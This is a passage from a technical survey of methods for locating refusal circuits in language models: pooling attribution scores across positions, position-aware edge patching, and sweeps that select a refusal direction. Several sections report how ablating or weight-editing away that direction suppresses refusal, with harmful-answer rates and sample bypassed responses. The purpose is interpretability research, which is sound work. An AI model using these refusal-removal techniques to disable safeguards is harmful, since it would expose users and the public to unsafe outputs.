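Suppose that edge A scores +8 at a template token and −7 at the last prompt token, while edge B scores +1 at each of twelve tokens. The ranking depends on how the analyst pools the scores:

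| Pooling rule (invented data) | Edge A | Edge B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 12 | B |
| Sum of absolute values | 15 | 12 | A |
| Largest absolute value | 8 | 1 | A |

Edge A has by far the larger effect at any single token, yet its sum is well below B's. Most of the gap comes from cancellation, because the −7 removes nearly all of the +8. The rest comes from overestimation, since even without the −7, A's sum would be only 8 against B's 12.

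Each rule suits a different purpose. The sum estimates the effect of patching an edge at all positions at once, assuming the separate effects add up. By that measure B matters more than A, since patching B everywhere would change the metric by 12 and patching A everywhere would change it by 1. The sum can mislead an analyst who wants to know whether the model uses an edge or where the edge acts.

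The sum of absolute values counts A's effects in full, but it grows with the length of the prompt. If the request had four more tokens at which B scored +1, B's total would rise to 16 and exceed A's. Errors in the gradient estimates also accumulate, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The sum also discards the sign of each effect. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns that ranking by absolute attribution can select edges whose effects oppose each other. A "refusal circuit" built this way may contain edges that push towards compliance, so the analyst should keep the signed scores as well.

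The largest absolute value doesn't grow just because more tokens have the same small effect. However, it would rank A above B even if B acted at a hundred tokens, and a bad estimate at one token can push an edge to the top.

The order of taking absolute values, summing and averaging matters too. *C-ΔΘ* ranks the edges of its refusal circuit by mean absolute attribution. Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts stops opposite effects in different prompts from cancelling, but opposite effects at different positions can still cancel unless the absolute value also comes before the sum over positions.

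An ordinary faithfulness test may not reveal the problem. If the circuit leaves out edge A at every position, it loses both the +8 and the −7, and the metric changes by only about 1. The circuit can then score well even though it omits an edge with large effects at two important tokens.

#### Pooling at the readout

The readout can also hide differences between positions. Cheng and colleagues average each edge's score over response tokens, and *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* sums the refusal direction's value over all prompt tokens. A circuit can match such a sum even if its value is too high at one token and too low at another. The 98.8% faithfulness of the 699-edge refusal circuit therefore doesn't show that the circuit restores the right value at each position.

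In a behavioural test, the model refused 95.3% of harmful prompts when only the study's 3,000 highest-scoring edges kept their normal values, compared with 93.8% normally and 6.3% with the direction removed. The summed target was therefore good enough to find edges that preserve refusal. But these were not the same edges as those in the connected 699-edge circuit, and the test doesn't show at which tokens they act.

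### How much the ranking changes in GPT-2 small

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the "Mary" and "John" task, using plain EAP scores. They ranked by the sum of absolute scores over positions and examples, then compared that ranking with two others. To measure cancellation, they summed signed scores within each example before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they took only the largest absolute score in each example.

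Some disagreement would arise from the choice of examples alone. As a control, they therefore applied the same pooling rule to three different subsets of the data. The table gives the share of top edges that differed between two rankings:

| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
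| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The model has 32,491 edges, so the top 1% is about 325. Changing the pooling rule would replace about 56 of these, while changing the data would replace about 13. The pooling rule also affected the order of edges in the top 1%. The rank correlation between rules was 0.76 for cancellation and 0.77 for overestimation, compared with more than 0.98 in the controls.

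More than four-fifths of the top edges stay the same, so a pooled circuit is not meaningless. But the rankings disagree most in the top 1%, where an analyst looking for a small circuit would choose edges. The comparison also doesn't show which ranking is better, because all three use the same approximate scores and none is a ground truth.

The size of these errors is hard to predict for refusal. Small effects can accumulate over far more positions in a 100-token request than in a sentence about Mary and John. Cancellation depends on whether an edge's score changes sign across positions, which may vary by task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cancellation removed 7 to 13% of the absolute total on prompts with repeated text.

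One easy precaution is to store the scores by position and pool them later. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this when tracing circuits in an image-generating model, where the graph for a single target typically has around 10,000 nodes. It builds the graph position by position, merges the nodes that represent the same feature, and keeps a map of where each feature was active. Someone studying refusal could likewise publish a compact circuit with a list of the tokens where each edge had its effect.

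### Position-aware edge attribution patching

Keeping the scores separate is easy for an edge whose two ends are at the same token, because the EAP formula already gives one term per position and the analyst can skip the sum. It is harder for information that moves between tokens. The usual graph treats an attention head as a single component for the whole sequence, so a transfer from position 12 to position 16 of the numbered example happens inside the head, and no edge represents it.

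*Position-aware edge attribution patching* (PEAP), the method of Haklay and colleagues, gives each head a separate node at every position and adds edges between those nodes. It uses the three kinds of vector involved in attention. At position $t$, the head computes a *query* $q_t$ and compares it with a *key* $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to $t$. The matches determine the attention weights $a_{t,j}$, and the head uses these weights to combine the *values* $v_j$:

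$$a_{t,j}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad z_t=W_O\sum_{j\le t}a_{t,j}\,v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $z_t$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$. To score an edge from $j$ to $t$, PEAP replaces one of the three vectors with its value from the counterfactual run, recomputes the head's output as $z_t^{*}$, and multiplies the change by the gradient of the metric:

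$$\mathrm{score}=(z_t^{*}-z_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_t}m.$$

For a head that reads from the end-of-turn marker (position 12) to the last prompt token (position 16), the edges are:

| Edge | What PEAP replaces | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $v_{12}$ | the content that the head reads from the marker affects refusal |
| Key | $k_{12}$ | the marker's activation affects refusal by changing how much attention it receives |
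| Query | $q_{16}$, only where the head compares it with $k_{12}$ | the last prompt token's activation affects refusal by changing how much it attends to the marker |

A value edge leaves the attention weights unchanged, so its score simplifies to

$$a_{t,j}\,(v'_j-v_j)^{\top}W_O^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_t}m,$$

with $v'_j$ the value from the counterfactual run. The score is therefore small if the head barely attends to position $j$, or if the value there is nearly the same in both runs. Changing a key or query alters the whole set of attention weights, because they must still add up to 1, so PEAP has to recompute the softmax.

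For refusal, it would be useful to score query, key and value edges separately. Cheng and colleagues' results from freezing attention weights and values suggest that value edges should score higher than query and key edges in a steering circuit. If query and key edges scored highly for an ordinary harmful request, attention weights would have a larger role in natural refusal than in steering.

PEAP still relies on a single gradient, so it has the same problem as EAP where the metric is flat. Combining PEAP with EAP-IG is an obvious extension, but the combined method would need its own validation.

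#### Building the circuit from the readout

PEAP builds its circuit backwards, starting from the logits at the final token. It repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. Finally, it removes any node with no path from the input embeddings. The search therefore starts at the readout position, where the metric is also measured.

A graph that separates positions has many more possible edges than a pooled graph. For the "Mary" and "John" prompts, Haklay and colleagues counted an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3 8B. Counted the same way, a 16-token chat prompt with a 30-token response would have about 76 million edges in Llama-3 8B.

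### Matching prompts of different lengths

To average the scores over a dataset, the analyst must know which tokens correspond across prompts. Counting positions from the end aligns the tokens in the template region but not those in the instruction.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a *schema*, a fixed list of labelled spans that covers every token of every prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", for example, "war" belongs to a span called "Subject". In another prompt, the same span contains "Black Plague". PEAP first scores edges between individual tokens. It then adds up the scores for all token pairs that connect the same two spans, and averages the totals over the dataset $D$:

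$$g_S(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_x(e)}g_x(e').$$

Here $e$ is an edge between two spans, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of matching token-level edges in prompt $x$. To test the circuit on a prompt, the analyst expands each span-level edge back into those token-level edges.

A schema aligns prompts with each other but not with their counterfactuals. PEAP subtracts one activation from another at each token, so the two prompts in a pair must still be the same length. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for circuit analysis, discards pairs whose lengths differ by default. In one of their tasks, Haklay and colleagues used average activations from 16 prompts instead of counterfactual pairs.

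Under this formula, scores are still pooled inside each span, so opposite signs can cancel and small effects can accumulate. If the whole template region were one span, edge A's +8 and −7 would again add to 1. Long spans are a particular concern for edges between positions, because a 10-token span and a 30-token span have 300 token pairs between them.

#### Letting a language model draw the boundaries

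Haklay and colleagues wrote some schemas by hand and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, write others. Claude proposed three schemas from three samples of five prompts, combined them into one, and then assigned the tokens of each prompt to spans. In a second version, it was also given the tokens that most influenced the analysed model's output, according to a simple gradient score.

The influence scores helped in a task about dates. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model has to continue with a number above 41, so only the last two digits of the first year determine which continuations are valid. Both the handwritten schema and the one informed by influence scores separated "17" from "41" in that year. Without the scores, Claude put all four digits in one span, which hid this distinction, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful.

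The researchers ran the automatic labelling three times for each setting and kept the best run. The runs chosen for the main results were fairly reliable: 92 to 100% of prompts received a valid set of spans, and the labels agreed with a human's for 82 to 100% of spans. In a single run, the share of valid prompts was sometimes as low as 48%. Newer models may do better, but a human should still check a sample, because a wrong label can pass the automatic test.

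### What the position-aware circuits gained

The experiments cover three tasks, each with 500 prompts for finding the circuit and another 500 for testing it:

| Task | Model | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" and "John" | GPT-2 small, Llama-3 8B | the name of the recipient |
| Dates | GPT-2 small | a final year later than the first |
| Gender bias | Llama-3 8B | which of two people a pronoun refers to |

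The main measure is *hard faithfulness*, the share of prompts on which the circuit's top next token matches the full model's. It is stricter than checking whether the circuit recovers the average logit difference, because a circuit can match that average and still predict a different token from the full model on many prompts. In every task, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than pooled ones. For the task involving dates, Haklay and colleagues describe the reduction as orders of magnitude.

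Part of this saving comes from how edges are counted. An edge in a pooled circuit has to be present at every position, so it counts many times, while a position-aware circuit can include it at a single token. The result still shows that most of those copies are unnecessary, but not that the position-aware circuit uses orders of magnitude fewer heads and MLPs.

Schemas that Claude generated with influence scores generally worked about as well as handwritten ones. In Llama-3 8B, the choice of schema made little difference on the name task, though Claude's schemas did slightly better in some runs. The handwritten schema came from research on GPT-2 small, so it may not have suited the larger model as well.

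In the bias task, a typical prompt reads, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about who "she" is. The researchers kept only cases where the model wrongly chose the nurse. Surprisingly, small circuits often favoured the doctor, the correct answer, and returned to the biased answer only as they grew. The effect was stronger when positions were kept separate. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers. A small circuit from a refusing model might likewise comply, so an analyst should look at several circuit sizes before deciding what the circuit does.

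#### The spans must keep the same order

Every prompt in a dataset must contain the spans in the same order, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The standard sentence begins "When Mary and John", with the recipient's name first, and a variant begins "When John and Mary". An edge from "Mary" to the first "John" is possible only in the standard sentence. Haklay and colleagues therefore analysed the two forms as separate datasets. Putting both names in one span would allow a single dataset, but it would mix the signals from the two names.

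All three tasks use short, templated prompts with a single word or number as the answer. The gains are good evidence that position matters for circuits on such tasks, but they don't show how well a schema would work on ordinary chat requests, which vary much more.

### A schema for a chat prompt

No published study of refusal appears to have used a schema of this kind, so the following design is a proposal. Leong and colleagues came closest when they patched the instruction and the template region separately, but they did not search for a circuit of edges. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a newer paper on refusal circuits, reports its results by layer and component. The tools are also at an early stage. Seth and colleagues include PEAP among the thirteen discovery methods in their toolkit, but they have validated it only on GPT-2 with the name task.

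The table divides the padlock question and a second request into the same spans, using Llama 3's template:

| Span | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Template before the instruction | same tokens | same tokens |
| Opening | "How do I" | "Please explain how to" |
| Request verb | "open" | "disable" |
| Object | "a padlock" | "a car's steering lock" |
| Condition | "without the key" | empty |
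| Last instruction token | "?" | "?" |
| Five template tokens, one span each | positions −5 to −1 | positions −5 to −1 |
| First response token | "I" | "You" |
| Later response | the remaining tokens | the remaining tokens |

The verb and the object have separate spans because either can make a request harmful. "Open a padlock" and "describe a padlock" differ only in the verb, while "open a padlock" and "open a jar" differ only in the object. The condition can matter too, and its span may be empty because schemas allow empty spans. Each template token has its own span, which prevents the cancellation in the invented example. Template tokens are identical in every prompt, so simple code can label them, and only the instruction needs labelling by a human or a language model.

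The thirteen spans reduce the roughly 76 million token-level edges of a 46-token conversation to about 21 million span-level edges. The analyst still has to compute the token-level scores first, so using spans helps with averaging and storage but doesn't save computing time.

Requests that name the object first break the required order. "This padlock is jammed. How do I open it?" has the object before the verb and a pronoun after it. The analyst could reword such requests, analyse them separately, or merge the verb and object into one span. Rewording is the simplest option for a first study, although the result then applies only to requests in the required order. Conversations with several turns would need a schema with separate spans for each turn.

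The response spans are useful only if the readout is in the response. This requires forcing a fixed response and running a separate search for each readout position or block of positions. Long answers also need several spans instead of the single "later response" span.

Such a design could also test whether Xu and colleagues' patching results arise because later response tokens take information directly from the template region. If so, value edges from the template tokens to the later response tokens should score highly. If the response instead continues mainly because it began with "I cannot", the strongest edges should start at the first few response tokens.

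## Selecting positions by a sweep and testing the resulting circuit

Storing scores by position shows where each edge acts, but the analyst still has to choose an extraction position and, in most designs, a single readout position. Some researchers fix the extraction position in advance. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) uses only the last prompt token, because refusal is first expressed there. Yamaguchi and colleagues average over all the template tokens after the request and compare only layers. The alternative is a *sweep*, which tries every position and keeps the one that works best.

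### The sweep for a refusal direction

The standard sweep comes from Arditi and colleagues. They computed a candidate direction at every post-instruction token and every layer, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Llama-3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gives 160 candidates. They then scored each candidate on 32 new instructions of each kind:

| Score | Intervention | Prompts | What it measures |
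|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | remove the direction at every layer and position | harmful | average log-odds of a refusal opening |
| Induce | add the direction at its own layer, at every position | harmless | average log-odds of a refusal opening |
| KL | remove the direction at every layer and position | harmless | change in the next-token distribution at the last prompt token |

The selected candidate is the one that suppresses refusal most, subject to three filters:

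$$(i^*, l^*) = \arg\min_{i,\,l}\ \mathrm{bypass}(i,l) \quad \text{where} \quad \mathrm{induce}(i,l) > 0,\quad \mathrm{KL}(i,l) < 0.1,\quad l < 0.8L.$$

Here $i$ is the position, $l$ the layer and $L$ the number of layers. The first filter requires that adding the direction makes a refusal opening more likely than not, on average. The second rejects directions whose removal disturbs the model's behaviour on harmless requests. The third excludes the last fifth of the layers. The procedure doesn't require generating text, and it takes about an hour for a 72-billion-parameter model.

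| Model | Position | Layer | Bypass | Induce | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −1 | 15 of 24 | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | −1 | 17 of 32 | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | −1 | 23 of 40 | −5.1 | 1.6 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | −1 | 62 of 80 | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | −5 | 20 of 32 | −6.7 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | −1 | 37 of 60 | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.069 |
| Gemma 2B | −2 | 10 of 18 | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.067 |
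| Gemma 7B | −1 | 14 of 28 | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1 | 14 of 32 | −5.3 | 5.9 | 0.073 |
| Llama-2 13B | −1 | 26 of 40 | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2 70B | −1 | 21 of 80 | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | −5 | 12 of 32 | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | −5 | 25 of 80 | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 |

The sweep selected the last prompt token in nine of the thirteen models. The template alone doesn't determine the selected position, because the two Yi models share a template but have different selected positions, as do the two Gemma models. Some selected directions only narrowly passed a filter. The direction for Llama-3 70B has an induce score of 0.126, so a slightly stricter threshold would have excluded it.

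Cheng and colleagues ran a similar sweep on three newer models. It selected position −1 in Gemma 2 2B, −4 in Llama 3.2 3B and −8 in Qwen3 8B. Position −8 exists because Qwen3's template adds an empty reasoning block when thinking is switched off. *COSMIC* (2025), another method for finding refusal directions, searches only the last five positions, so it could not have selected −8.

They also changed the selection rule. Instead of minimising the bypass score, they minimised

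$$\sigma(\mathrm{bypass}) - \sigma(\mathrm{induce}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into a probability. They measured bypass by subtracting the vector rather than removing its component. The choice of rule can change the winner even when the scores stay the same:

| Candidate (invented data) | Bypass | Induce | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position −5 | −10 | 0.1 | −0.52 |
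| Position −1 | −5 | 4 | −0.98 |

The original rule selects position −5 because its score of −10 is lower than position −1's score of −5. The combined rule selects position −1. Both candidates reduce the probability of refusal on harmful prompts to below 1%, so reducing it further counts for little under the combined rule, and the choice depends on the induce score.

### What the sweep optimises

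A sweep finds the direction that gives the most control over the opening of the response, which may not come from the position where the model decides to refuse. The sweep can select a position because the harmful and harmless averages differ there in little besides refusal. At the last prompt token, by contrast, the difference may also include preparation for particular opening words.

The selected position can also change with training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied the sweep to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The sweep selected position −4 in the base model, −2 after supervised fine-tuning and −1 in the instruct model, all at layer 11. In Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, it selected −1 for both the base and instruct versions. Training may have moved the relevant computation in Llama, but the shift could equally come from near-ties between candidate positions.

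One result from the same paper is a reason for caution. Adding the base model's direction, taken from position −4, to the fine-tuned model made it refuse 85% of inputs, more than the same direction achieved in the base model. The direction therefore gave strong control over the fine-tuned model, even though that model's own sweep had selected position −2. It transferred less well to the instruct model.

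Publishing every candidate's scores would show whether the winner was clearly ahead. The analyst can also redraw the 32 validation prompts of each kind and repeat the selection. If the winning position alternates between −5 and −1 across redraws, the sweep has found several usable vectors but provides little evidence about position.

The analyst can learn where the signal matters by keeping the selected vector fixed and running a second sweep, which removes the vector at one token at a time and then at groups of tokens. If refusals persist when the vector is removed only at position −5, other positions must carry the signal or rebuild it. This second sweep is a proposal, but it follows the same logic as patching by region.

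### Repeating discovery at the next position

If a circuit depends heavily on which of two neighbouring template tokens we choose, it needs a narrower description than "the refusal circuit". We propose testing this by finding a circuit at each position, comparing the two circuits' edges, and scoring each circuit on the other's readout. Researchers have used these steps to compare steering vectors and types of prompt, but apparently not neighbouring positions for refusal.

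Suppose the sweep selects position −5 in a Llama-3 model, which is the end-of-turn marker, and the analyst compares it with position −4, the marker that opens the assistant header. Logits are useless as a readout at either position because the next token is part of the template and is the same in every prompt. The projection onto a refusal direction works at both. The analyst should first use the same vector and layer at both positions, so that only the readout position changes, and then repeat the comparison with each position's own vector. A difference that appears only in the second comparison comes from the vectors.

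For circuits $C_p$ and $C_q$, found at positions $p$ and $q$, the overlap of their edges is the *Jaccard index*:

$$J(C_p, C_q) = \frac{|C_p \cap C_q|}{|C_p \cup C_q|}.$$

Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 600 have a Jaccard index of 600/1,400, or 0.43. This is stricter than the measure Cheng and colleagues used for steering methods, which divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit and would give 0.60.

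The cross-test divides the faithfulness of the borrowed circuit by that of the circuit found at the readout itself:

$$T_{p \to q} = \frac{f_q(C_p)}{f_q(C_q)}.$$

Here $f_q$ is faithfulness with the readout at position $q$. An invented result shows why both directions matter:

| Circuit found at (invented data) | Faithfulness at −5 | Faithfulness at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Position −5 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
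| Position −4 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The circuit found at −4 recovers 90% as much at −5 as the circuit found at −5, but the circuit found at −5 recovers only 66% as much at −4 as the circuit found at −4. This would make sense if the later token, −4, reads from the earlier one and then does further computation, since its circuit would need to include both stages. The causal mask prevents the earlier token from reading from the later one.

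The two circuits should contain the same number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits for copying rare and common words, and the rare-word circuits were usually larger. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to circuit size.

The test must also keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which lets information flow through edges outside the circuit. Two quite different circuits could both pass this looser test, which raised the accuracy of a shared core of edges by 22 to 85 percentage points in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

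#### Attribution at the readout

Moving the readout may change a position-aware circuit almost automatically. If attribution for refusal is as concentrated at the prediction position as it is in the copying task (64 to 74%), most of the attribution will shift when the readout moves by one token, and few edges in the two circuits will match if their positions are compared too.

However, the copying figure may overstate how concentrated attribution is for refusal. The two prompts in each copying pair differed only in their last five tokens, so attribution at every earlier position was zero. An even split over those five would have put 20% at the prediction position. Harmful and harmless requests differ throughout the instruction, so attribution can be nonzero at many more positions.

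A simple precaution is to calculate the overlap twice, once with all edges and once without those that end at the readout position. If the circuits disagree only in the first calculation, they share their earlier stages and differ mainly in the last step. A pooled circuit needs a separate comparison, because pooling treats the same edge at positions −5 and −4 as identical.

### How much circuits vary anyway

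Two circuits found at the same position also differ if they come from different prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each type of word, it drew three independent sets of prompts and found a circuit for each set using ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect.

Circuits for the same type of word had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest, where only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. But the circuits' average accuracy on one another's prompts was 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own, so different edges were poor evidence of different mechanisms.

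The paper also checked that its tests could detect a real difference. It trained small transformers on two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, with a cue token determining which rule applied. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, and their accuracy on the other rule fell to 57.7%. A position that changes the mechanism should therefore lower both measures.

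Results for behaviours closer to refusal are limited. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and redrew the contrasting examples once. The circuits' edges changed more for sycophancy than for toxicity, yet the steering vectors built from the circuits had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, so a stable steering effect doesn't show that the underlying circuit is stable.

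The level of detail also affects how much circuits overlap across examples. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models, including arithmetic, name completion and science questions. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then collected the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. With EAP-IG, this common set covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the units were attention heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

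The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent largely because different tasks used the same components. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A refusal circuit made of whole heads and MLPs may therefore look stable across positions simply because the model uses those components for nearly everything.

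The published overlaps give a rough sense of scale:

| What changed between the circuits | Units compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, copying task (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | edges | 0.385–0.795 |
| Prompts, sycophancy (*CircuitSteer*) | edges between features | 0.58 |
| Prompts, toxicity (*CircuitSteer*) | edges between features | 0.77 |
| Extraction seed only (*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*) | top ten groups of edges | 0.78–0.80 |
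| Task, using EAP-IG throughout (Li and Subramani) | heads and MLPs | 0.56 |
| Method, EAP-IG or RelP on the same task (Li and Subramani) | heads and MLPs | 0.23 |

These values come from different models, methods and units, so none is a general threshold. An overlap of 0.56 between two positions could reflect ordinary sampling variation in one design and be no higher than the overlap between unrelated tasks in another. Using the same model and method, the analyst needs to compare the overlap with that between circuits from new prompts at the same position, and with that for a circuit of equal size from an unrelated task.

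#### A comparison across prompt sets

One workable design is to draw six sets of prompts and find a circuit at both positions in each set. The analyst then compares the average overlap within a position with the average overlap between positions:

$$\text{gap} = \bar J_{\text{within}} - \bar J_{\text{between}}.$$

Both averages should use only pairs of circuits from different prompt sets. Two circuits from the same prompts share some sampling noise, which would make the positions look more alike than they are.

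The pairs are not independent, because each circuit belongs to several of them. A permutation test accounts for this by swapping the two position labels within some of the prompt sets and recalculating the gap. Six sets give 32 distinct arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. With five sets, the smallest is 0.06, so the result cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three extractions in general and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

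A statistically clear difference can still be unimportant. In that paper, the difference between word types was clear in every model but was only 0.013 to 0.032, and the circuits remained largely interchangeable. The cross-test should therefore count for more than the overlap. If circuits transfer as well between positions as between prompt sets, the choice of position matters little in practice.

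If circuits vary greatly even at one position, the first remedy is to use more prompts. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that stability rose steadily with dataset size. It calls an edge stable if it appears in more than 90% of repeated runs and unstable if it appears in fewer than half. Another option is to keep only the edges found in most runs, though the reduced circuit needs its own faithfulness test.

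Discovery settings need to stay fixed throughout the sweep, because a change of settings between two positions could easily be mistaken for an effect of position. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied several of these settings at once for GPT-2 small on a task about dates. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and just one appeared in more than 90% of them.

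### Checks beyond the neighbouring position

A circuit can be stable across positions and still fail for other reasons. The table marks which checks researchers already use:

| Check | What failure looks like | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring position | circuits transfer less well between positions than between prompt sets | proposal |
| Held-out prompts | faithfulness drops on new requests | published practice |
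| Repeated selection | new validation prompts select another position | proposal |
| Random circuits of equal size | a random circuit does about as well | published practice |
| Free generation with a classifier | the logit score recovers, but the text complies, evades or makes no sense | published practice |
| Added or removed system prompt | the effect largely disappears | published for refusal directions, proposal for circuits |
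| Extra template token | the circuit works only at the old position number | proposal |

#### Held-out prompts

Choosing the best of 160 candidates on a small validation set favours those that happen to suit its prompts, so the winner's score tends to overstate its performance. Arditi and colleagues dealt with this by testing the selected direction on 100 harmful requests from a separate benchmark and 100 harmless ones, after removing any overlap with the earlier sets. A circuit study likewise needs separate prompts for selecting the position, finding the edges and testing the result.

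They also filtered out harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse and harmless requests it was likely to refuse, judging by the first-token score. This makes the sweep cleaner, but it removes the cases that best separate harmfulness from refusal. The final test should report results on some of these cases too.

#### Random circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each discovered circuit with 100 random ones of the same size, and every discovered circuit beat all 100. This is a weak test because the random edges didn't have to form connected paths, and a disconnected circuit can't carry much information from the prompt to the output.

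Li and Subramani used a stricter control for disabling components. They drew a random set from outside the circuit that matched the circuit's size and its mix of heads and MLPs. The mix matters because some circuits consist almost entirely of MLPs, which a purely random choice would rarely select. For Boolean logic, disabling the circuit did little more damage than disabling the matched set, even though the same components recurred across examples. The components of a refusal circuit could likewise recur across examples without being especially important.

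#### Free generation

The last test of a circuit is the text that the model writes when only the circuit is active, or when it is disabled. Arditi and colleagues' two measures, stock refusal phrases and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, disagreed in instructive ways:

| Request | Response after suppressing refusal | Refusal phrase? | Judged safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the Earth is flat | offers to help, then explains that the Earth is round | no | yes |
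| How to make a bomb | gives what is essentially a recipe for a bath bomb | no | yes |
| A script for breaking into a laboratory | says it cannot help, then gives a harmful answer | yes | no |

If a circuit removed the refusal phrase in the first two cases, phrase matching alone would count it as a success, even though the model never gave harmful help. The judge should therefore assess separately whether the model declined, whether it did what the user asked and whether the text is coherent.

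With 100 test prompts and a refusal rate of 85%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference of a few points between the circuits from two positions would therefore require more prompts, or a comparison of the two results on each prompt.

#### A changed template

Changing the text around a request can greatly change the result. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several models to remove the refusal direction, then tested them on harmful requests with and without the default system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% and 74.8%. Further tests suggested that the wording of the system prompts did not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

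A more specific test for a study of positions is to add a neutral token, such as a line break, between the end-of-turn marker and the assistant header, which moves the marker from −5 to −6. If the sweep selects −6, the marker itself seems to matter, but if it still selects −5, distance from the response may matter more. The analyst should first check that the model still refuses and answers at its usual rates, because an unfamiliar template can change its behaviour.

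The analyst should also test the circuit on a new template, matching positions by the token's role, and then repeat the search on that template. If the old circuit fails but the new search finds a faithful one, the original result was specific to the original template.

### What a report should state

A reader who wants to reproduce or judge the circuit needs the following details about positions:

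- the exact template, token by token, including any system prompt, assistant header and reasoning block
- the extraction position and layer, how the analyst chose them, and the scores of the closest competitors
- the intervention positions, and whether the analyst replaced the whole residual stream, one component's output or only the values that attention reads
- the readout positions and metric, and whether the response was forced or freely generated
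- how the analyst aligned prompts of different lengths and pooled scores across positions
- the overlap and cross-test results for neighbouring positions, next to the same results for new prompt sets
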